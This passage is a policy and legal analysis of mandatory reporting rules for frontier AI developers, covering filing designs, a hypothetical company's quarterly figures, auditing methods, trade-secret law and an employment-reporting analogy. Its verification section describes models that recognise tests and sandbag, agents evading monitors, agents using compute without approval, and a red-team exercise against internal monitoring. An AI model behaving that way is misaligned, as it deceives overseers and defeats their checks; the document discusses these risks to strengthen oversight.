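ARI adapts the securities forms 10-Q, a quarterly report on a company's finances, and 8-K, which reports a major event such as a bankruptcy or a change of chief executive.

ARI's quarterly report would cover the automation of AI R&D in four broad categories, and developers would give the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each. Estimates, such as the number of hours people would have needed to do the agents' work, would only supplement these measures. Relying mainly on auditable measures is sensible, given how little weight METR put on staff estimates at Anthropic.

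Each report would also state how much autonomous work people examined and whether their oversight was meaningful. ARI would judge oversight by conditions that include:

- people can intervene, and do, before the AI's work feeds into other research;
- the amount and speed of the work leave a supervisor able to assess each automated action properly;
- the supervisor has the information and resources to check that the system is safe; and
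- the review process keeps people in real control of decisions.

The second condition is too strict if "action" means every step an agent takes. One of Anthropic's monitors checks more than a billion agent decisions a month, and no company could have people assess them all. The regulator would have to define an action as something larger, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training code. Otherwise every developer would fail the test, and the regulator couldn't use it to tell which one had the weakest oversight.

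A developer would have to file within four business days of discovering a material change. The filing would give auditable measures of the change and describe any safeguards in the company's framework that the change had activated.

ARI does not define "material", and the threshold would affect how often developers must file. If the regulator set it at a 50% rise in agent use within a month, OpenAI would have had to file in the autumn, because its median researcher's use rose by 62% between September and October. During rapid growth, a developer might have to file every month. Charnock and colleagues warn that such frequent filings could encourage rushed or improper reporting. A developer could also delay discovering a change by not looking at its logs, so the rule should require a monthly calculation and count the filing deadline from the date the result is due.

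ARI would protect good-faith corrections and penalise nobody for a truthful disclosure "alone", but the statute should explain what "alone" means. If Northmoor truthfully reports that nobody approved 60 changes to its monitoring software, the regulator should still be able to penalise it for breaking its promise. Otherwise a company could avoid a penalty for any violation by reporting it. ARI's penalties for false statements apply only to deliberate ones, so they would not cover careless errors in figures the company never checked, unless the certificate requires the signatory to have checked them.

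### The IAPS report

The IAPS guide asks developers to argue, with evidence, that a model is safe to use inside the company. The format is meant to suit California, New York and the EU. The guide covers harm by an AI system acting on its own and harm by an employee or contractor. For each, the developer discusses means, motive and opportunity. A model's research skills are evidence about its means, its behaviour when it appears that nobody is watching is evidence about its motive, and its permissions are evidence about its opportunity.

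A developer would update this argument within 14 days if one of those factors became more worrying or a serious, unforeseen incident cast doubt on the argument. If three months passed without an update, it would still file a report, which could largely repeat the previous one. Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and an annex with enough technical detail for others to repeat the tests. Details of protections against insiders would go in a separate confidential annex.

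The two designs would cover different changes. If Northmoor gave its existing agents access to the training code without giving them more of the work, the IAPS rule would require an update, but ARI's might not. If the agents began running many more experiments with the same permissions, ARI's rule would be more likely to apply.

The IAPS report explains much more than figures can, including why a company thought a model was safe. But it is less useful for comparison, since developers do not have to include every item on its list of evidence. Its three months also run from the previous report, so if one company files an update in February and another in March, their next reports could cover different periods.

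A regulator could combine the two by collecting ARI's figures from every developer for the same calendar quarters and requiring the IAPS argument whenever a developer starts using a riskier model internally. Developers could then cite the quarterly figures in their arguments, and examiners could check whether the figures support them.

### A completed filing

Northmoor's report for the third quarter might look like this, with the monthly totals left out.

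| Line | Reported figure | Could an outsider recompute it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute for AI R&D | 750 million chip-hours: 450 million for training, 30 million for evaluation, 210 million for agents' work and 60 million for other uses | Yes for the total, from cluster logs; the division depends on the company's labels |
| 2. Internal use of a new model before dangerous-capability tests finished | 9 days | Yes, from access logs and test records |
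| 3. Agent transcripts | 40 million, of which monitors flagged 60,000 and people read 650 | Yes, from monitoring logs |
| 4. Median time from action to flag, flag to review, and review to fix | 4 minutes, 2 days and 5 days, with 310 cases still open | Yes, from timestamps |
| 5. Compute that agents used without approval | 12 million chip-hours, with a limit of 250 per agent | Yes, from cluster logs and permission settings |
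| 6. Decisions reserved for people | 41, of which AI agents made none | Partly; records show who approved a decision but not who really made it |
| 7. AI-written code changes | 250,000, of which people reviewed 10,000 (4%) | Yes, if the records mark what AI wrote |
| 8. Hours people would have needed to do the agents' work | 1.5 million to 6 million | No; this is the company's estimate |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading such metrics in combination. Northmoor has 160 transcripts for every AI-written change. If that ratio fell to 40 next quarter while the agents' computing power and output both grew, Northmoor might have changed what it counts as a transcript. The regulator could notice the drop without asking for more data.

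### Checking the figures

Examiners would first check whether the total is complete. Suppose Northmoor rents all its chips at $2 an hour. The 750 million chip-hours it reported should have cost $1.5 billion, but its rental bills come to $1.62 billion, enough for 810 million. The missing 60 million chip-hours could belong to an unreported affiliate, or to customer services that the R&D figure rightly excludes. For chips a company owns, examiners would have to use cluster logs and electricity records instead of rental bills.

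This check catches work left out of the report but not work reported in the wrong category. Northmoor could label part of its agents' research as evaluation, and the total would still match the bills. Chan and colleagues note that systems for classifying compute use still need to be developed, so examiners would have to inspect individual jobs.

Examiners can test those labels by sampling records at random. They, not the company, should draw the sample. If 1% of the 10,000 reviews that Northmoor reports never happened, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If 10% never happened, a sample of 30 has about the same chance. Sampling also shows whether the company counts quick glances as reviews. It can't find work that left no record, so the check on totals should come first.

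Examiners can test a reported result more directly by repeating the evaluation. To do this, they need the same copy of the model and the same questions, tools and scoring rules. Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers document their safety evaluations with the underlying code and data. Repeating an evaluation can expose scoring errors and weak test conditions. The full test records can also reveal selective reporting, which Chan and colleagues consider a risk when results are poor.

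A regulator that repeats a company's test could get the same misleading result if the model recognises the test and either behaves better than usual or deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic checked for sandbagging in a 24-hour review before it began using its Mythos Preview model internally.

Examiners can build tests from real past work and compare the results with logs of the model's ordinary use. A model that fails a coding test but completes harder work every day deserves a closer look. None of these countermeasures is enough against a model that reliably recognises tests and behaves well whenever it expects monitoring, so regulators should not accept a reassuring test score as sufficient evidence that a model is safe.

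The monitors used for lines 3 and 4 need to be tested separately, because a log can't show what a monitor missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator could require such exercises every year. Its staff would need access to the systems as well as the records.

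Whistleblowers can reveal facts that no log contains, such as an instruction to count a quick glance as a review, or a computing cluster left out of the report. ARI would protect them by statute, and their disclosures could lead to a for-cause examination. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, though officials would not have to read those reports. But as AI agents take over more research, fewer employees may be placed to notice problems.

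IVOs can check whether a developer's controls work in practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give them timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and each assessment would have to describe any material limit on that access. But the developer chooses its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient.

ARI proposes stronger safeguards, partly because it thinks no healthy market for IVOs exists yet. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, the developer would choose an IVO to work alongside the examiners, and eventually the government would assign a second IVO. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no IVO could depend on one developer for too much of its revenue. A large difference between two assessments would prompt a review, which might reveal that one assessor had been careless or too friendly to the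 developer.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic if the penalties are small. Northmoor spends $1.5 billion a quarter on computing power, or about $1 million every 90 minutes, so a single $1 million fine would hardly matter to it. Daily fines and personal liability for the executive who signs would matter more. The regulator would still have to prove that a false statement was deliberate, so companies should keep the drafts and instructions behind each filing, along with the logs.

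## Protecting trade secrets and respecting legal limits

The power to demand a figure from a company is separate from the power to publish or share it, and in the US different laws govern the two. A regulator may be entitled to demand Northmoor's computing totals, yet one of its officials could commit a crime by posting them online. The Constitution and a paperwork statute limit what an agency may demand, while freedom-of-information law, a criminal statute and the rule that government must pay for property it takes limit what it may release.

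### Demanding business records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts apply it leniently to compulsory reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had required salt producers to report in detail how they were complying with an order against joint price-setting. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, requiring only that the agency have authority to ask, that the request not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. The agency did not need to suspect a violation first, which matters for routine reports because regulators collect them without suspecting anyone.

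A requirement to report defined counts should easily meet this standard, but a standing demand for raw data might not. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city ordinance that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its hosts every month, largely because the demand was so broad. A rule that made Northmoor upload all 40 million of its agent transcripts each quarter would be open to the same objection. Collecting counts first and drawing samples later is cheaper and legally safer.

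The company must also have a chance to object before it faces a penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police arrest a hotel owner for refusing to show the guest register on the spot. To enter a company's offices without its consent, examiners generally need an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant for a routine inspection under a neutral plan. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated trades, such as firearms dealing and mining, but AI development has no comparable history of regulation. A statute should therefore let a developer take an objection to a judge within a few days and require the developer to preserve the records in the meantime.

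### Compelled speech

Mandatory reporting also raises a First Amendment issue because it compels companies to speak. Courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, when the state compels opinions or political speech. They apply intermediate scrutiny to most commercial speech, asking whether the law directly advances a substantial public interest without going much further than necessary. They can apply an even more lenient test to purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a company's own products.

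Most of the recent cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the court upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report prices, costs, profits and the reasons for large price rises. The majority treated the reports as commercial speech and held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented over the duty to explain pricing decisions but accepted the duty to report several plain figures, including prices and sales revenue.

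The same court drew a similar line in November 2026, in a challenge to California's climate laws. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), a divided panel let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found two other requirements likely unconstitutional: reporting emissions by suppliers and customers, and reporting climate-related financial risk, which would force companies to make subjective predictions on a politically contested issue. The ruling is preliminary, but it left the 10 November deadline for the permitted figures in force (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

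Even a requirement to report counts may violate the First Amendment. *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, excerpts a ruling on a law that made platforms report to the state how they define hate speech and disinformation, with statistics on the posts they flagged in each category. The numbers were factual, but the categories forced companies to take positions on political questions.

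Reporting chip-hours, test dates and review times is like reporting a company's own emissions, and reporting rented chips is like reporting purchased electricity. Requiring developers to report what customers do with a model would be closer to the supplier reporting that the court rejected. The written arguments requested in the IAPS guide, and the quarterly summaries that California already requires, depend on a developer's judgement of catastrophic risk, so they are easier to challenge than a table of counts. A state could reply, however, that preventing mass casualties is a stronger interest than informing investors.

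However, unlike emissions figures, confidential figures about an unreleased model inform neither investors nor buyers. The court treated emissions figures as commercial speech because they bear on capital transactions, and the Oregon law covers drugs already on sale. For an unreleased model, the regulator would have to justify the requirement by its own need for the information, as agencies do with tax returns and accident reports.

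Keeping reports confidential makes a reporting requirement less burdensome, but courts may still reject it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make online businesses write assessments of how their services might harm children, even though the state would have kept them confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities confidentially report the names of their major donors. That case was decided on freedom of association, which a count of chip-hours doesn't threaten, but two of its facts should concern any agency that collects confidential reports. The trial court found no concrete case in which collecting the names in advance had helped an investigation, and the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. A regulator of AI developers would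 be in a stronger legal position if it could show how officials use each item on its form.

In a case now before the Ninth Circuit, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels speech, destroys trade secrets and is too vague to follow, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law. The company wants strict scrutiny, and legal experts told Transformer that a broad ruling in its favour could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November and cited the drug-price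 and climate rulings. A win for California would help other disclosure laws, but it wouldn't settle what a state may demand in confidence, because AB 2013 requires a public statement.

The Supreme Court could also change the rules. The drug makers' association has asked it to review the Oregon case. The first question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, is whether intermediate scrutiny applies to a reporting duty, and the duty passes it, whenever the duty aims to correct product-specific "information asymmetries". *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that the Court asked the federal government for its views in June.

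In the Oregon case, the drug makers had argued only against the clause on reasons for price rises, but the trial judge declared the whole reporting requirement unconstitutional, and an appeals court had to restore it. To reduce that risk, an AI reporting law should put each metric in its own clause and state that the others remain in force if a court strikes one down.

### The ten-person rule

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it asks ten or more persons identical questions. The agency must invite public comment for 60 days and then for another 30. Approval lasts up to three years.

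A regulator that supervises only five developers would usually still need OMB approval to require reports from them. OMB's regulations treat a reporting duty in any generally applicable rule as reaching ten or more persons, however few companies it covers. They also presume that a request to all or most of an industry reaches ten. An agency might rebut that presumption for a one-off letter to five developers, but a quarterly form that it sets by regulation would need approval.

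The government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a federal form that lacks a valid OMB number. Courts have refused to apply that defence where a statute itself imposes the duty to file, as with tax returns, so Congress should put the basic filing requirement in the act.

An agency that wanted to redefine human review would also need OMB's approval again, which could take months. The White House would have some control over which metrics the agency could keep. Congress can exempt a reporting scheme from the Paperwork Reduction Act, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't. State regulators don't have this problem, because the Paperwork Reduction Act binds only federal agencies.

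Once an agency has opened an investigation of a particular developer, it can question that company without approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The exemption doesn't cover a general inquiry into a whole industry. A regulator investigating Northmoor could therefore ask about its falling review share immediately, but might need OMB approval to ask every developer the same questions.

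### What a federal agency may release

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a company. For decades, many courts asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on food-stamp spending at individual stores. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

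Northmoor's chip-hours would qualify if the company had never published them and the agency had promised confidentiality. Anthropic could not claim this protection for its 26% automation figure, because it announced the figure itself. Oversight data is less certain to qualify, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that information is not commercial merely because its release would hurt a business. A requester could argue that the share of planted flaws that reviewers missed is a safety record, not commercial information. Even when information qualifies, an agency can withhold it under the exemption only if it reasonably foresees harm from release or another law forbids disclosure.

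Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who releases a company's confidential business information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal. A company that learns of a planned release can sue to stop it. A statute or a properly made regulation can authorise publication, so a legislature that wants the public to see some figures must say so expressly. ARI's blueprint would require public summaries only for its category on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The blueprint doesn't specify which freedom-of-information exemptions would protect the other filings.

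The Constitution may also require the government to compensate companies when it discloses their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to use and disclose test data the company had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether disclosing them is a taking depends on the law in force when the company submitted them. The statute guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking for which the government owed compensation. The company had no such claim over data it submitted after a 1978 law gave notice that some of the data could become public.

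An AI reporting law should therefore specify, from the day it takes effect, which lines of the reports officials will publish. But this warning may protect the government less than it did in *Monsanto*, because the company in that case got permission to sell a pesticide in exchange for its data, while a developer gets nothing in return for filing a quarterly report. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that a Massachusetts law caused an unconstitutional taking by making tobacco companies report their ingredients and letting the state publish them.

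The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about Oregon's power to publish drug makers' trade secrets in the public interest. It weighed the law's economic effect, the companies' reasonable expectations and the nature of the state's action, and found that none supported a challenge to the power as a whole. The industry argues that publication makes a secret worthless, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). In its petition, PhRMA (2026) also asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their secrets. Because AI developers have not been closely regulated for long, they have a better claim to such expectations than drug makers.

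Companies will claim secrecy more often than they need it. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report, and PhRMA puts the total at over 10,500 by the end of 2023. The state had never published any of the information claimed as secret. A regulator with a short form can avoid disputes over such claims by deciding in advance which lines to keep secret and which to publish.

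### Three confidentiality clauses

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's public-records law: incident reports, reports of internal-use assessments and reports from employees. The developer doesn't have to prove that anything in them is secret. But the exemption in AGORA's copy of the law covers only those three, so if the legislature required developers to report automation levels in a separate filing, it would have to add that filing to the list.

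Article 78 of the EU AI Act puts more duties on the officials. They must ask only for data they strictly need, keep it secure, delete it once they no longer need it, and protect trade secrets, including source code. The deletion duty suits raw logs better than quarterly figures, which are useful because a regulator keeps them. Article 78 also leaves more room for public requests than California's exemption does, because under the EU's general rules on access to documents, an overriding public interest can outweigh a company's commercial interests.

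The FRONTIER Act's express exemption is too narrow. Section 5, which covers IVOs, protects assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials disclosed "pursuant to this section". Large developers would file their quarterly summaries under section 4, which has no such clause. Section 4 does require the Under Secretary to provide a confidential channel and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Those assurances should help the summaries qualify under Exemption 4, but a requester could argue that Congress protected one set of documents and deliberately left out the other.

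Even the protection for IVO material has a possible flaw. Since 2009, any new statute that exempts records from disclosure has had to cite section 552(b)(3), the paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act that allows such exemptions. The U.S. House bill cites only section 552. A court might overlook the mistake because Congress's intention is plain, but there is no reason to take the risk. Trahan could fix both problems in her rewrite by replacing "this section" with "this Act" and adding the full citation.

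The bill handles redactions better than California's law does. Under both, a developer that blacks out part of a document it must publish has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The bill would also require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so a regulator could check whether the missing passages were really secret.

### When only five companies file

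Publishing industry totals is a common way to inform the public without exposing any one company's figures, but it works poorly when the industry has only a few companies. Suppose five developers report the computing power their agents used, and the regulator publishes a total of 900 million chip-hours. Northmoor's agents used 210 million, the largest developer's used 390 million, and the other three developers' used 180, 70 and 50 million. Northmoor wants to know the largest developer's figure.

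| Who does the sum | What they can subtract | Left for the others | What they know about the largest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | Nothing | 900 million | At most 900 million |
| Northmoor | Its own 210 million | 690 million | At most 690 million |
| Northmoor and the developer with 180 million | 390 million | 510 million | At most 510 million |
| The same two, who also know that each small developer used 40 to 80 million | 390 million, then 80 to 160 million | 350 to 430 million | Between 350 and 430 million |

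In the last row, the two companies together can estimate a rival's figure to within about 10% either way. Statistical agencies often withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within a fixed percentage, say 15%. This total would pass that test because the upper limit Northmoor can calculate alone is 77% too high, but the test doesn't account for companies pooling their figures. Two rivals that swapped figures would run a legal risk, but a cloud company that rents chips to both already has much of the information, and an investor with a stake in each may have it too. The regulator should therefore test each total against what pairs of companies could work out together and against what is publicly known about their chips.

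Publishing an average is no safer than publishing a total, because everyone knows how many companies filed and can calculate the total from the average. A median can be worse, because with five filers it is one company's exact figure.

| Remedy | How it would work here | What rivals could still learn | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The agency publishes "500 million to 1 billion" | The pooling pair could place the other three's total only between 110 and 610 million | A rise from 510 to 990 million would not show |
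| Delay | The agency publishes the 900 million a year later | Last year's figure, which says less about current plans | Warning of a fast change while there is time to act |
| Suppression | The agency publishes no total | Nothing from this line | The whole figure |

Withholding one figure also tends to require withholding others. If the regulator withholds the 900 million chip-hours for agents' work but publishes 3 billion for all activities and 2.1 billion for everything except agents' work, anyone can calculate the missing figure by subtraction. The regulator would have to withhold a second figure too.

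Delaying publication would be the most harmful way to protect the metrics that change fastest. With a one-year delay, the public would have learned of the rise in Anthropic's automation figure long after it happened. For computing power, publishing ranges is the better default, with the ranges narrowing as more companies submit reports. Figures on how quickly people review flagged work need less protection. The regulator could publish them for each company by name, as long as they didn't reveal to attackers which kinds of action the monitors miss.

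Incidents are hard to disguise, even in the anonymised yearly reports that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require. If a report described an agent breaking into an open-source platform in July 2026, readers could identify OpenAI even with its name removed.

### Theft from the regulator

Hackers have stolen confidential filings from regulators. In 2016 they broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used unpublished earnings figures to make more than $4 million, according to the commission's lawsuit. In January 2024 intruders broke into a system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses, which the plants had filed with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agency found no evidence that data had been taken, but warned the plants that the intruders might have had access to it.

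A regulator can reduce the damage from a leak by holding less information. It needs the quarterly figures on its own systems, but it can leave transcripts, source code and model weights with the developer and send examiners to inspect them there. Replacing company names with codes would do little, because with only five companies filing, readers could identify each one from the size of its figures. Papers from an examination might describe how an agent could evade a monitor, so they need stronger protection than the reporting form. The regulator should keep them on separate systems and record everyone who opens them.

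An examiner who inspects one developer and then joins its rival will also remember the first company's computing plans, even without taking any files. ARI would restrict such moves and rotate examination teams, but the restrictions need to be brief enough that the agency can still recruit.

### Sharing with other officials

Some sharing is useful. For example, an agency that finds signs of a cyberattack should be able to tell the agency that defends government networks. When one federal agency shares information it has collected with another, the Paperwork Reduction Act subjects the recipient's staff to the same penalties for unlawful disclosure that the first agency's staff face. That rule does not cover state officials.

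The FRONTIER Act's opt-in for state attorneys general could put copies of the quarterly summaries in 50 more offices, each under its own public-records law. SB 53's public-records exemption applies to reports made under state law, so it might not cover a federal summary in the California attorney general's files. The FRONTIER Act provides for secure transmission but doesn't require states to keep the summaries confidential after receiving them. Congress should make equivalent protection a condition of opting in.

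California officials may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. The clause allowing this doesn't mention the quarterly summaries, which are the documents most relevant to gradual change, so it is unclear whether a specialist agency could see them.

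Congress can ask an agency for almost any record, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't authorize the agency to withhold records from Congress. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups expect the new Congress to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A statute could direct the regulator to brief committees in closed session first, but information could still leak.

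The law could also give the figures much stronger secrecy if a federal statistical agency collected them under a pledge to use them only for statistics, but then nobody could lawfully use them to investigate a company. That would suit the confidential industry totals that Chan and colleagues suggest, but it would defeat a scheme whose reports are meant to open investigations.

### Returning data to rivals

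Detailed exchanges of information between a few large rivals can breach competition law, because companies that can see each other's output find it easier to stop competing. This may limit what a regulator can tell developers about how they compare with the rest of the industry. Developers will want to know, and a regulator might hope that a poor comparison would shame a company into improving. British tractor makers, four of which held about 80% of the market, shared sales data drawn from the government's vehicle-registration forms. The European Commission banned the exchange in 1992, and the EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998.

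US regulators used to publish a rough guide to which data exchanges in health care were safe. An independent party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, and no provider could account for more than 25% of any figure. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees that an exchange is safe. The total in the example above would have failed the 25% limit anyway, because the largest developer accounts for 43% of it.

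A company is unlikely to break competition law just by obeying a reporting law. The greater legal risk is that rivals could coordinate using the figures regulators send back, for instance by tacitly agreeing how little to spend on oversight. Sharing the figures could do harm even without coordination, since a developer that learned it was behind in computing power might cut testing to catch up.

The regulator can instead tell each company how it did against a published standard, such as reviewing serious flags within two days. It can also warn every developer about a method that agents have used to get past a monitor, without revealing whose monitor failed or how much computing power the agents had.

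## What employment reporting shows

Since 1966, American employers have sent the government a yearly form with counts of their staff by race and sex, and officials have used the counts to help decide which companies to investigate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which collects the form and enforces the federal law against job discrimination, is now trying to abolish the form. Some of its reasons would also apply to AI reporting.

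### The EEO-1 form

Private employers with at least 100 staff, and certain federal contractors with at least 50, must file the EEO-1 form every year. An employer sorts its staff into ten job categories, such as professionals, sales workers and labourers, and counts the men and women of each racial or ethnic group in each category. The count covers one pay period late in the year and leaves out applications, hires and promotions. A company with several sites reports figures for each one, so the EEOC can examine a single site as well as the whole company.

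In its July proposal to abolish the form, the EEOC (2026) estimated that 110,000 employers file about 2.2 million of these reports a year. Filing costs employers $273 million, or about $2,500 each, and costs the agency another $3.9 million.

Section 709(c) of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the legal basis for employment reporting, requires employers to keep records relevant to whether anyone is breaking the law and to file any reports the EEOC prescribes after a public hearing. The EEOC can decide whether to require reports at all.

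The categories have changed several times. The first form counted four minority groups in nine job categories. Employers classified people by looking at them, but since 2005 the EEOC has preferred that employees identify themselves. The EEOC first put people of Southeast Asian origin in no minority group, then counted them as white on two of its other forms, and in 1978 moved them to a category for Asians and Pacific Islanders. Someone comparing figures across those years could mistake a change in definition for a change in hiring.

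The EEOC may publish totals but not any one company's form, according to National Law Review's *The End of an Era?*. An official who discloses a company's figures before legal proceedings begin commits a crime. Many large companies now publish their own forms, partly because shareholders have pressed them to.

### From a headcount to a lawsuit

The EEOC begins by comparing a company with other companies. Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how the agency has used the forms to find disparities between groups and job categories within a company, and to track trends by industry and region.

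Comparing an employer with similar ones can change how officials handle an individual complaint. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). Suppose a woman complains that a car dealer refused her a sales job. If women hold far fewer sales jobs there than at similar dealers, the investigator has a reason to ask for everyone's hiring records. If the numbers are similar, the investigator can ask for less. Jenny Yang, a former EEOC chair, makes this second point in Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Plan to Cut Race, Sex Reports Carries Downsides for Agency* (2026). Critics of the form tend to overlook this benefit to employers.

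The agency can also open an investigation when nobody has complained, if one of its commissioners signs a charge against the employer. A commissioner did this to a California supermarket chain whose workforce was almost entirely Hispanic. According to a magistrate judge's filing that Bloomberg Government cites, the commissioner acted because of the company's own EEO-1, not a report of discrimination.

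In a systemic investigation, the EEOC then collects the evidence that the form lacks. It asks for applications, hiring records and interviews, and can go to court to enforce a subpoena. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, it must try to settle before it sues.

To win a suit over a pattern of discrimination, the agency must prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure", not just a few isolated incidents. The Fifth Circuit applied this test in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Bass Pro Outdoor World, L.L.C.* (2016). If the agency succeeds, the court presumes that the company rejected individual applicants because of that policy, and the company must show a lawful reason for each rejection.

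### Bass Pro Shops

Bass Pro sells fishing and hunting gear from large stores across the United States. In February 2007 an EEOC commissioner signed a charge alleging that the company had discriminated against African American applicants and employees nationwide since at least November 2005. The agency later added Hispanic applicants and other groups to the allegations.

During the three-year investigation, Bass Pro produced more than 230,000 pages of documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Bass Pro Outdoor World, LLC* (2014). In April 2010 the EEOC concluded that it had good cause to believe the charge. It told Bass Pro that the company had hired about 1,000 fewer Black and Hispanic workers than expected, and that the odds of this shortfall occurring by chance were less than one in a million.

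The settlement talks failed largely because the EEOC would not fully explain that calculation. It had compared data from Bass Pro with figures for competitors and the census, but it refused to hand over its model or let the two sides' experts meet. The agency asked for $35 million and later $30 million. Bass Pro offered $1 million, then $1.7 million, and would go no higher without seeing the statistics. The judge found that both sides had been stubborn, but that the EEOC had not acted in bad faith.

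The EEOC sued Bass Pro in September 2011. Its first complaint was nine pages long and relied on statistics without naming any victims, the ABA Journal reported. After the judge dismissed part of it, the EEOC filed a 247-page version that described about 200 rejected applicants and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, gave workforce figures for 24 stores. The Fifth Circuit let the case proceed in 2016. Bass Pro had denied the allegations, ABC13 reported, but it settled for $10.5 million in July 2017, more than ten years after the charge. The EEOC announced that the company also agreed to appoint a director of diversity and change how it recruited.

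The EEO-1 reports helped the EEOC justify its case against Bass Pro, but the agency could not have won with them alone. Yang recalls that the complaint cited them as evidence of "strikingly low representation" of minorities, and finds it hard to imagine the agency filing such a case without them. But the reports only count a store's employees. The agency needed Bass Pro's hiring records and testimony from rejected applicants to show who had applied and why managers turned them down. The EEOC also accused the company of destroying applications and other records, and the yearly headcounts could not have replaced the information in them.

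### What the standard deviation measures

The usual statistical test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the figures. Suppose a company has 400 sales staff, of whom 84 are women, while women make up 30% of sales staff at similar companies. If the company hired from the same pool without regard to sex, it would have about 400 × 0.30 = 120 women. Chance would move the number up or down, and the standard deviation measures the typical size of that movement:

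standard deviation = √(400 × 0.30 × 0.70) = √84 ≈ 9.2.

The company has 36 fewer women than expected. The standard deviation is 9.2, so the shortfall is about 3.9 standard deviations. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

The Supreme Court indicated in two 1977 cases that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an unlikely explanation. In one of them, *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, it added that a gross disparity alone can sometimes establish a preliminary case of systematic discrimination, which the employer then has to answer.

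*Hazelwood* also shows how much the result depends on the comparison group. The school district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom were Black. In the wider area, 15.4% of teachers were Black, which implies about 62 Black hires and a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. Without the city of St. Louis, which was making a special effort to recruit Black teachers, the share was 5.7%, which implies about 23 Black hires and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right.

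The test measures how surprising a gap is, which is different from how large or how important it is.

| Sales staff | Women | Expected at 30% | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 (21%) | 30 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 84 (21%) | 120 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 40,000 | 11,600 (29%) | 12,000 | 91.7 | 4.4 |

The largest company misses the benchmark by only one percentage point, but its result is the hardest to explain by chance, because chance has little effect on percentages in a group that large.

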